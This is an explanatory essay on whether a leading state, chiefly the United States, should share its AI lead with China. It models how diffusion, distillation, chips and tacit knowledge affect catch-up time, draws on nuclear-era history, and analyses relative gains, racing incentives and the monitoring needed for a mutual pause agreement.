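# When a leading state would share its technological lead with a rival

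## What it means to share a lead, and the leader's other options

A technological lead, or gap, is the difference in capability between the state that is ahead in a technology (the leader) and the rival behind it (the laggard). Analysts often measure it in months, as the time since the leader reached the laggard's current level. When the technology affects military power, the leader has to decide what to do with its lead. One option is to share it by deliberately handing over know-how, models, access or control. The United States faced that decision over nuclear weapons after 1945 and faces it again over artificial intelligence, where China is the laggard. A laggard can also gain knowledge through leaks, theft and ordinary publication, but then the leader gets nothing from the rival in return.

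A leader that is far ahead could demand a lot in return for sharing its technology, but it feels little pressure to make a deal. Once the laggard has drawn close, the leader has more reason to want a deal but little left to offer that the laggard could not soon work out alone. President Trump gave the usual argument against sharing in September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Whether that is good reasoning depends on how long the lead would last without sharing and what China could give in return for part of it.

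The question is a practical one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Many researchers expect transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the strategic position of whichever state has them first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how the United States and China might restrain AI development, treats the laggard's programme as a potential source of global catastrophe in its own right, so a leader cannot make itself safe just by being careful at home. The laggard is also close behind. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones.

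### What a leader can hand over

"Sharing AI" can mean anything from giving a rival money to giving it a veto. The table lists these options roughly from the smallest concession to the largest. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without its maker.

| What the leader hands over | Can the leader take it back? | How much it helps the recipient compete |
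|---|---|---|
| Benefits: money, medicines, finished products | It can stop future deliveries | Little, unless the sums could pay for an AI industry |
| Access to a system that the leader still runs | Yes, at any time | Somewhat: users work faster, and developers can learn from the answers |
| Research know-how | No | Much, if the recipient has the chips, data and people to apply it |
| Model weights | No | Much at first, less as the model ages |
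| Computing hardware | Rented over the internet, yes; delivered chips, no | Very much, if chips are what the recipient lacks |
| A say in decisions | On paper, yes; in practice it depends on who controls the machines | No new capability, but a hold on how the leader uses its own |

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) discuss most of these possibilities in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They write mainly about poorer countries and warn that programmes aimed at competing states would face greater political and security difficulties, but much of their analysis still applies to rivals. Money is the most flexible thing to give, but that flexibility is also a drawback for a leader, since a rival can spend the money on whatever it likes, including chips and researchers.

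Access leaves the most control with the leader, because the model stays on the leader's machines and outsiders only send it requests and receive answers. The leader can offer last year's model or a narrow one for medicine, limit the speed, log every request and switch the service off. But a rival can still use the answers for distillation, which means training its own model on them so that it picks up part of what the stronger model can do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, names large-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories as one reason they have stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants the government to act against them, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. No one disputes that distillation works, though, and a leader that withdraws access cannot take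 back what a rival has already learned.

Know-how covers the code, the model's architecture, the training and fine-tuning procedures, and what the developer knows about making hardware and software work together. Developers rarely publish everything another laboratory would need to repeat a training run. Dennis and colleagues point out that even a full account would be of limited use to a recipient without chips and data, and that chips are of limited use without engineers. Economists call a recipient's ability to understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. China's is high, since by Anthropic's own account its laboratories have world-class researchers and plenty of data.

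Sharing weights gives the recipient a working copy of one system. The recipient can study the copy, adapt it and remove its safeguards, and the leader cannot undo any of this later. The weights do not include the training method, so the gap reopens when the leader trains a successor, unless the copied model is good enough at AI research to help the recipient build its own successor.

Hardware ranks high in the table because the laggard is China, which appears to be short of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. If those figures are roughly right, chips would help China more than almost any document could. Know-how would rank higher for a laggard with plenty of chips but few skilled people. The form of the transfer also matters, because the leader cannot take back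 chips once it has shipped them, whereas the owner of a cloud data centre can grant, adjust or withdraw access from one day to the next.

A say in decisions can range from the right to add to the tests that every new model must pass to a veto over training and deployment. It doesn't expand what the recipient can build, but it does protect the recipient against what the leader will do with the technology once nobody can stop it, which may be the recipient's greatest fear.

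Writers on AI governance distinguish benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Of the options listed here, subsidised medicines and supervised access are benefit-sharing; unrestricted weights, offensive military technology and vetoes are power-sharing. The distinction blurs with scale, because a large enough and irrevocable stream of money also gives the recipient power. It still affects what the leader can ask for in return. Benefits may persuade a country without a frontier programme to accept safety rules, but a rival asked to give up its own most advanced work would have to consider that the leader, by then far stronger, could later stop providing them.

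So the things a leader can most safely share are of little use in securing a major deal. A leader likes to offer cloud access because it can withdraw it, but the laggard values it less for the same reason. Dennis and colleagues argue that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them may end up more exposed than if it had never had them.

### Five courses open to the leader

Sharing competes with four other policies, and each of the five has a price.

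The leader can try to keep its lead, which *Agreements Have a Clock* defines as staying ahead at every moment until it reaches the last milestone of AI development. This requires speed. The leader cannot go slower than the laggard for long, even if its safety researchers want more time. The leader's advances also speed up the laggard, because some of the laggard's progress is diffusion, meaning progress that comes from the leader's discoveries rather than the laggard's own research. The leader can reduce diffusion through secrecy and export controls, but secrecy restricts open science and export controls reduce sales.

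Anthropic wants the United States to widen its lead. It calls for tighter controls on chips, measures against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, which it believes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It fears that an authoritarian state with such a technology could automate surveillance and repression. It also worries about safety, because in a neck-and-neck race companies would feel pressed to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, also favours a longer lead, to allow more time to manage risks and to gain leverage over China.

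Export controls reduce sales for the leader's chipmakers and may push the laggard to build its own industry, although Anthropic finds little evidence that China's chip programme will challenge the American and allied position. The laggard's reaction is harder to estimate. A state that watches the gap grow may decide that it has to act while it still can. Leverage, the benefit that both pieces mention, helps the leader only if it eventually trades that leverage for something, which again raises the question of what to offer.

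Of the leader's options, slowing down worries governments most. Pacing means developing the technology no faster than safety work can keep up, and a leader that does this alone uses up its lead. How long it can pace before losing the lead depends on the catch-up time, which is how long the laggard would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The laggard's programme also keeps creating risks, managed only as carefully as the laggard chooses, so the leader gives up its position and gets only part of the safety it wanted. *Agreements Have a Clock* takes a more hopeful view of the same facts, arguing that a mutual agreement is worth having because both governments fear falling behind a rival that does not hold back.

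A mutual slowdown has a weakness too, because each side can advance for a while before the other notices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game theory study, models AI firms whose newest capabilities stay inside the company for some time before rivals can observe them. The longer that delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. States that develop AI in secret would face the same temptation, probably more strongly.

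The fourth option is to share. The leader gives up some of its lead, much of it permanently, and may get restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the laggard agrees to stay out of one dangerous line of technology and the leader passes on discoveries in others. Sharing may also calm a race without any explicit bargain, because a laggard that expects a portion of the gains loses less by coming second. But Dennis and colleagues note that technology transfers may bring the laggard close enough to think it can win, and so draw it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A leader known to reward restraint also gives other states a reason to start programmes that they can then offer to stop. Sharing a dangerous capability also creates another place from which criminals or spies might steal it.

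Last, the leader can take preventive action, using war or sabotage to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Against a nuclear-armed state, this risks everything the leader hoped to protect. The gain may also be modest, because a strike on data centres destroys machines but not the researchers' knowledge, so it mostly delays the rival. The laggard can take preventive action too, and a leader that plans to pull far ahead has to take that into account. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* refers to proposals for an agreement that the United States and China would both keep because each could sabotage or destroy what the other is building.

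Governments combine these options. A leader can, for example, keep its best models to itself and still exchange accident reports. At the September summit, Trump refused to slow down American AI or open it up, but around the same time the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, which is due to meet in November. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they go best when the American advantage is large.

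### Why two states can miss a deal that both would like

Suppose a car's owner will sell for anything above $4,000 and a buyer will pay up to $5,000. Any price in this *bargaining range* leaves both better off than walking away. For a leader and a laggard, walking away means a race, or in the worst case a fight. Both outcomes would harm the two states, which creates room for a deal. The more harm a race would do, the more possible deals both would prefer to it. A leader that expects to win quickly and safely will see little reason to make concessions.

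The parties may fail to reach a deal even when many possible deals would benefit both. Suppose a homeowner and a builder agree on the price of a new kitchen in a place without courts. The builder could take payment in advance and leave, or the owner could refuse to pay once the work is done. Both foresee this, so the kitchen doesn't get built. This is a *commitment problem*: a deal that both sides want now fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Likewise, no court can enforce a deal between the United States and China. The laggard can start racing again once it has the know-how, and the leader can stop sharing once the laggard has held back.

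The problem gets worse when the parties expect their strength to change. Suppose an employer wants to sign a trainee to a ten-year contract at today's wage. The trainee, who will qualify next spring and expects better offers then, would rather wait, or would sign now and ask for more later. The trainee's market value hasn't changed yet, but the expected change already affects what each will accept. A *power shift* between states is an expected change in how well each would do in a conflict. Transformative AI could produce a very large power shift in favour of whichever state develops it first.

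A state may also need to count *relative gains*, meaning how much more or less it gets than its rival, rather than its absolute benefit. Suppose two grocers on the same street could build a car park together, and both would gain customers. If one would gain twice as many and could use the profit to undercut the other, the other might do better to refuse. A leader that reasons this way might turn down a research exchange that speeds up both programmes, even if its own scientists would learn a good deal from it.

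Finally, governments *discount the future*, which means they value later benefits less than immediate ones, like a person who takes $90 today over $100 next year. They do this because they face elections and because distant forecasts are uncertain. A government that cares mainly about the next two years may keep a lead that it expects to lose in five, since the loss will fall on its successors. Heavy discounting also weakens promises. A bargain whose benefits arrive slowly holds only while both sides value the remaining benefits more than what they could gain at once by breaking it, and a state that believes the decisive period in AI is a year or two away may give very little weight to anything it would receive after that.

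## How fast transferred know-how closes a technology gap

A leader considering a transfer needs to know how soon its rival would catch up without help, and how much sooner with it. This depends partly on the recipient, because the same document can save one laboratory a year and be useless to another.

### What the recipient has to know already

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's ability to recognise the value of an outside discovery, understand it and use it depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. They cite an experiment by Anderson, Farrell and Sauers in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood the concepts behind it. A firm's own research therefore produces results and also keeps its staff able to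 follow what others discover.

A firm cannot quickly buy this background. It can hire experts, but they take time to become useful because they don't know its equipment, routines and problems. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, since it no longer notices which discoveries matter. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. If states work the same way, a transfer most helps a rival that already has a strong programme, which is also the rival the leader has most reason to worry about.

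Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had earlier put the recipient's skill into an equation. They were interested in the delay between the discovery of a technique and its use in the economy, and they pointed to American farmers, among whom the better educated adopted new methods sooner. In their model,

improvement per year = c × (T − A)

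where T is the best technology known, A is the technology in use, and c is a number that rises with education. The recipient learns fastest when it is far behind, because there is more to learn. It never quite catches a moving frontier, though. Suppose the frontier improves by 5 per cent a year and the recipient closes 20 per cent of the gap each year. The frontier then settles at 25 per cent above the recipient's level and stays there. Education that doubled c would halve that figure. If the frontier stopped moving, the gap would shrink towards zero.

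The equation alone predicts that countries very far behind will learn fastest, whereas lockout suggests that they may learn almost nothing. Both can be right if c is close to zero for a country without the relevant scientists. The equation is therefore a better guide to a laggard like China, which can already follow the leader's work.

### Catching a leader that stops, and one that slows down

Li Gan, the economist who wrote *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds something that Nelson and Phelps left out, which is that the laggard also makes discoveries of its own. In the simplest version of his model,

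laggard's progress per month = a + δG

Here a is the laggard's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, own research keeps removing the same amount from the gap every month. Diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left, so its contribution gets smaller and smaller. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

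T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. The lag in months before the halt is a different quantity. If the laggard had been keeping pace with the leader, both were moving at a + δG, and the lag was G/(a + δG).

Gan takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts. It suggests that the laggard is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. If the lag is six months and the gap is set at 100 units, then to fit both estimates the laggard's own research must add about 3.4 units a month, and diffusion must close about 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month.

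| Months after the leader halts | Gap left (units) | Laggard's progress per month (units) | Share of that progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

The lagging state closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. Its progress then slows because it has little left to learn from the leader, and closing the rest takes another six months.

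In the full version of the model, where research also speeds up as chips accumulate and AI helps with AI research, Gan finds that 81 per cent of the laggard's initial progress comes from diffusion. He is clear that the model implies this figure and that nobody has measured it. It follows from the assumed lag and the assumed 12 months the laggard would take to catch a halted leader. In the simple formula, a four-month lag would put the share at 94 per cent and an eight-month lag at 58 per cent. The 81 per cent therefore isn't evidence that American discoveries drive Chinese AI. A laggard that was six months behind and did all its own research at a steady speed would catch a halted leader in six months, so anyone who thinks the United States could stop for a year and still be ahead has to believe that China depends heavily on American discoveries.

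A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it moves at speed v, the gap drifts towards a resting level of

(v − a) / δ

In the example, the leader keeps the gap at 100 units by moving at its full speed of 16.7 units a month. At half speed, the gap shrinks towards 37 units. The laggard never overtakes, but its catch-up time falls from 12 months to just under seven, which leaves the leader a smaller margin. The leader would eventually lose the lead only if it slowed to less than 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of its full speed, and even then it might finish the race first.

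Gan's equation extends easily to deliberate transfers, though he doesn't work through them. Suppose the leader transfers enough know-how to halve the gap and keeps advancing at full speed. The gap starts to reopen, and half of the transfer's effect is gone in about five months. If the leader instead halts after the transfer, the laggard catches up in about eight months, compared with 12 if the leader halts without one. Halving the gap saves only a third of the time because the transfer replaces the part the laggard would have closed fastest on its own.

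A lasting exchange can lower the resting gap. If regular contact between laboratories doubled δ, the resting gap would halve for as long as the contact lasted. Chips that doubled the laggard's own research would cut the resting gap by only about a quarter, but the leader could not reverse that by ending the contact. These figures are calculated as if a gift changed only the gap, so they would not apply to a model that could do AI research, which would raise a as well.

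### Why blueprints are not enough

A single number for diffusion leaves out a lot of work that the recipient must do, and nuclear weapons are the best-documented example. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used bomb designers' recollections to show how much of the designers' work depended on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that words, equations and diagrams do not capture. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the bomb, and later engineers would have to reinvent it.

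The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, underestimated how hard the bomb would be to design. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because the design work would be too easy, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand people.

The Soviet Union had about as much written help as a lagging state could hope for. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence documents on the plutonium bomb. The Soviet physicist Yakov Terletsky recalled finding about 10,000 pages of reports, mostly secret American ones, in the safes of the secret police, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, which covers Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists could also understand the material. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a US Air Force Academy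 report, traces the programme's scientific basis to outstanding Soviet nuclear physics before the war. Copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, as Michael Aaron Dennis (2013) notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

Relearning skills took up only part of those four years. The Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry to produce plutonium, however much information its spies supplied. Espionage brought forward a bomb that the Soviet Union would have built anyway, but estimates of the time saved are guesses about how the programme would have gone without it. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, a saving of two or three years. The web article *Atomic spies* puts the saving at several years at least.

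When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed. One explosion didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The designers were trying out new designs and materials, so the failures are better evidence about inexperience than about copying. Pakistan is closer to a case of pure copying. According to press reports, China gave it bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Michael Dennis thinks that this did little to speed up the Pakistani programme. He concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme, but causes early failures, higher costs and delay.

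A finished machine is more useful for copying than a drawing. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East, and the Tupolev design bureau took one of them apart to copy it. Soviet factories used metal in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to recalculate parts throughout the aircraft. Their copy, the Tu-4, was a good one and first flew in May 1947, but the American B-47 jet bomber flew before the end of that year. The effect of a single transfer fades in roughly this way in Gan's equation.

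Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying advanced weapons has become harder. A modern fighter or submarine has so many interacting parts that the imitator needs much the same industrial and scientific base as the original maker. Their main case is China's difficulty in matching the American F-22 fighter despite extensive cyber espionage. They dispute the common belief that latecomers have an advantage because they can skip the cost of research.

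### Why AI may be easier to copy

An AI model's weights can be copied exactly without a factory, and nothing in the history of the Soviet bomb is quite comparable. Cohen and Levinthal allow for such cases, because they argue that a firm's own research matters much less when outside knowledge is easy to absorb.

Equipment can also take over work that once required tacit skill. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", as Michael Dennis describes it. Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. Similarly, AI developers now download standard code for much of what specialists once had to write.

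Training a new frontier model still takes judgement that is hard to write down, such as which data to use or whether to abandon a run that is going badly. Researchers can probably acquire this judgement faster than the equivalent in weapons design. Michael Dennis reports that an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to become a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Young companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have come close to the frontier in much less than ten years, but they did so in a country with many trained researchers. A state without such researchers might find the same code and papers of little use.

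### What has kept Chinese laboratories close

Observers disagree about the size of the present gap. In April 2026, Chan estimated it at several months or more. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Both could be right, because Chan's estimate is in months and the index's figure is in test scores, and a few points on a hard test can take months to gain. Gan's calculation uses the lag in months, so a small difference in scores doesn't show that his six-month figure is wrong.

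Distillation has received the most political attention. Chan told Congress that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented large distillation campaigns, some run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. He wants the government to stop them but doesn't think they fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only up to a point. This limit is much like the one on diffusion in Gan's equation. A copy has less to learn from the original as it gets closer to it, and imitation alone is unlikely to take a laboratory past the model it imitates.

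Chan gives more credit to Chinese research. DeepSeek reduced the computing a model needs to select which parts of a long text to focus on, and Z.ai, another Chinese company, adopted the method. Moonshot AI developed a design that handles very long texts with much less computing and memory. Chinese laboratories also compress their models by storing numbers less precisely. American laboratories work on the same problems, but Chinese ones need the solutions more because they have fewer chips.

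Many of the best Chinese models have open weights and come with detailed technical reports, whereas most of the best American models are available only as a paid service. Much of what is shared through open weights therefore now comes from China, and Chan notes that a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups build on Chinese models. Gan's equation has no term for what a leader learns from the laggard. American developers presumably learn something from these releases, so an agreement to share research would be less one-sided than the equation suggests.

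Staff who change employers could bring know-how that isn't written down. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in Washington in the 1930s, he hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it, because published papers had not been enough for other builders. Chinese laboratories would have similar reasons to hire people from American ones, though it is hard to say how much of their progress came this way. Cohen and Levinthal's finding about newcomers suggests that a few hires would most help laboratories that already have strong teams.

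Computing power is the one advantage that Chinese laboratories cannot gain by learning from others. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, so they must use older equipment that wastes more of each batch and raises the cost of every chip. Chinese laboratories partly get around the shortage by using smuggled chips and computing power abroad.

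The chip shortage also makes borrowed ideas harder to use, because a laboratory has to test a published method in training runs before relying on it, and distillation needs chips too. In Gan's model, chips speed up only the laggard's own research and don't affect diffusion. If China's shortage slows both, the leader's know-how is worth less to China now than the equation implies, and it would be worth more if China got more chips.

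Anthropic describes the American lead in computing power as substantial but says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. This could be because know-how crosses borders much more easily than hardware, or because Chinese researchers are good at working with less computing power. The evidence so far doesn't separate the two explanations, but the difference matters to a leader deciding whether to withhold knowledge. In the full version of Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter, which represents tighter limits on hardware, lengthens it to 13.5. If Gan's assumptions are about right, even very effective secrecy would delay China's catch-up by about three months.

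## What a lead is worth when it is large, small, growing or shrinking

A three-month delay can be worth a great deal to a leader or almost nothing, depending on what either state could do with the technology in that time and whether the gap was going to grow or shrink anyway.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made relative gains the centre of his case against optimists about international cooperation. No authority stands above states to protect them, so today's partner may use its gains as tomorrow's enemy. In a passage that Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes, Grieco wrote that states aim above all "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". He put the idea in a formula:

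value of a deal = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

Here k measures how much a state minds falling behind, and Grieco thought it was above zero even between allies. Lieshout tried the formula on a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts, although under Grieco's verbal argument it should refuse. With k at 0.8, the deal is worth −3, so the state refuses.

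Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that a state should compare a deal with what will happen without one, and the formula leaves that out. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance. Likewise, a leading state that expects an uncontrolled race to end in catastrophe could accept an agreement that strongly favors its rival.

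Grieco treated k as a property of states. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a game-theoretic model to trace it to the constraints that states face. If a rival could turn extra gains into a successful attack, both sides have to watch the gap closely. If any attack would ruin the attacker, they can focus more on their own gains.

Nuclear weapons seem to put the United States and China in the safer situation, unless one of them expects AI to let it attack without suffering much harm. The usual argument for cooperation in repeated games is that the players will meet again. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a political scientist who follows Powell, points out that this argument fails if one player can eliminate the other.

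Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the number of competitors also matters. Concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less among more than two, because a state that loses a little ground to its partner can still gain on everyone outside the deal. In an exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model left out other reasons to worry about a rival's gains. But even on Snidal's account, frontier AI is close to the worst case for cooperation, since only two states are near the front.

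Lieshout argues that differences in capability also lower k, a state's sensitivity to unequal gains. A state far ahead can let its rival gain more from an exchange and still be far ahead afterwards, whereas a state only slightly ahead could lose first place by doing so.

### Why a laggard gives up or fights on

The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied a similar contest between firms in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). Two firms advance through a series of stages towards a prize, and each decides at every point how hard to try. More effort makes the next advance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. A follower far behind would have to win many stages in a row to benefit from its effort, so it tries less hard, and the leader can then ease off a little too.

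*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) examines whether the gap between a leading firm and its rival tends to grow. In the model, competition mainly tends towards whichever situation gives the two firms more combined profit. Suppose a clear leader earns 10 and the follower nothing, while two level firms earn 3 each. The leader would lose 7 if the follower drew level, and the follower would gain only 3, so the leader puts in more effort and the gap tends to widen. Economists call this *increasing dominance*. If level firms earned 6 each, the follower would gain 6 by drawing level and the leader would lose only 4, so the gap would tend to close.

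A state is less likely than a firm to give up, because a beaten state still has to live beside the winner, while a firm can leave the market and put its money elsewhere. China might therefore keep spending even when it is so far behind that a company would stop. Diffusion also makes it cheaper for China to stay in the race. These models give some support to the hope that a very wide lead would discourage the laggard, but they treat the prize as fixed, and losing may be worse for a state the more powerful the leader is.

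### Six months under steady and accelerating growth

A six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan measures progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Progress accelerates because computing power grows and the models help with the research, which by the end goes ten times as fast for the same amount of computing. The table applies his equation, on a scale of 0 to 100, to a laggard that repeats the leader's path exactly six months later. The last column shows the gap if both had moved at a constant speed and still taken 18 months.

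| Months since the leader began | Leader | Laggard | Gap | Gap under steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 33.3 |
| 12 | 29.4 | 9.9 | 19.5 | 33.3 |
| 15 | 49.3 | 17.8 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 18 | 100 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 33.3 |

Under steady growth, a laggard six months behind is two-thirds of the way to the finish when the leader gets there. Under accelerating growth, the same six-month lag leaves it less than a third of the way. Yet at month 12 the accelerating race looks closer than the steady one, so a leading government that judged its lead by comparing models then would undervalue it.

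With *compounding returns*, progress already made speeds up further progress. If the laggard is half a year behind and gets the same boost half a year later, the gap in capability widens but the lag in months stays the same. The lag grows only if the leader turns better AI into something the laggard cannot copy on the same schedule, such as more revenue to buy chips. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to the laggard, shortens the lag.

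The current lag is about as long as the one in this example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, which makes it hard to tell whether it is growing or shrinking.

There is some evidence, most of it from AI companies, that AI systems have begun to contribute to AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the research. The figure measures who led the work, so it doesn't show how much faster the research went. If AI turns out to speed up research a lot, the second half of the table is a better guide to the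 value of a lead than the first.

### Who wants a deal now and who would rather wait

Suppose the two states could divide a prize worth 100, and racing would cost each of them 10. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 70 from the race and will not accept less in a deal. The laggard expects 10, so it will not let the leader have more than 90. Both can therefore accept any deal that gives the leader between 70 and 90. The table repeats the calculation for four invented cases.

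| The lead | Leader's chance now | Chance next year | Leader's possible share now | Possible share next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and growing | 80% | 90% | 70–90 | 80–100 |
| Large and shrinking | 80% | 65% | 70–90 | 55–75 |
| Small and growing | 55% | 70% | 45–65 | 60–80 |
| Small and shrinking | 55% | 45% | 45–65 | 35–55 |

A leader whose lead is large and growing can expect better terms next year, so it would rather wait. The laggard wants a deal now, but the leader may want to reopen it later, when it is stronger. The leader could still prefer an early deal if the race itself is dangerous. If the two would split the difference in any deal, and waiting a year would raise the leader's share from 80 to 90 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the race destroys the whole prize during that year is below about 11 per cent.

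A small lead that is growing gives the leader an even stronger reason to wait. Its share would rise from 55 to 70, so it should accept a risk of up to 21 per cent to get there. The laggard has a 45 per cent chance today but only 30 per cent next year, so it badly wants an agreement now. If the leader refuses, the laggard would prefer a confrontation now to one later. This makes a small growing lead more dangerous than a large growing one, where the laggard's chances are poor whether it acts or not.

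When a large lead is shrinking, the leader is the one that wants to settle early, while it can still get 70 or more, and it has plenty of know-how to offer. The laggard can expect a better share by waiting, so the leader has to compensate it for settling now. The leader could do this by sharing technology, but that may also speed up the decline it worries about. The laggard will also have less reason to keep to the deal as it grows stronger, which is the kind of commitment problem that Powell (2006) treats as a cause of war.

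A leader with a small and shrinking lead is in the greatest hurry and has the least to offer. The laggard expects to be ahead within a year, so it may value a promise that the leader will hold back its own programme more than it values know-how. Such a deal would look much like one between equals.

So far both sides have agreed on the trend, but governments often won't. A leader with a 55 per cent chance of winning today might expect 70 per cent next year, while the laggard expects its own chance to rise to 60. Together they expect 130 out of a prize of 100, so no division today can give both what they hope to get by waiting. If the leader instead expected its chance to fall to 40 and the laggard expected its own to fall to 30, each could get more today than it expected later. Pessimism on both sides would make a deal easier, even though the two forecasts cannot both be right.

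Mutual optimism is easy to imagine in AI. American officials can point to their advantage in chips and to AI that speeds up AI research, while Chinese officials can point to how quickly their laboratories have followed. Each also knows more about its own unreleased models than about its rival's. A leader could correct an optimistic laggard by showing evidence that the gap is growing, but the laggard would also learn from that evidence that its best chance to act is now.

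### How long an agreement to pause can last

In Gan's agreement game, each of two governments either pauses its AI development or continues it in secret. Each government values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4, which the two would split evenly in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan calculates the other payoffs the same way.

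| What a government gets | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| If it pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| If it advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both governments prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Gan chose all these values for illustration and says there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control.

Monitoring changes the choice because a government that learns of cheating in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheater with 1.0. A cheater that is not caught in time gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement yields 2.5, so a government that maximises its average payoff, as Gan assumes, has no reason to cheat once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. About two in three attempts would still succeed at that level, so a nervous government would probably insist on a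 higher chance of detection.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, meaning the time between the start of cheating and the moment when a response comes too late. If inspections produce findings at an average rate of m per month and the window is w months, then

chance of timely detection = 1 − e^(−mw)

Deterrence therefore requires m to be at least 0.383/w. A shorter window needs more intensive inspection, which costs each government 27m in the example. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from a joint pause over a race. The agreement can hold only if

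0.383/w ≤ 1.5/27

and that requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

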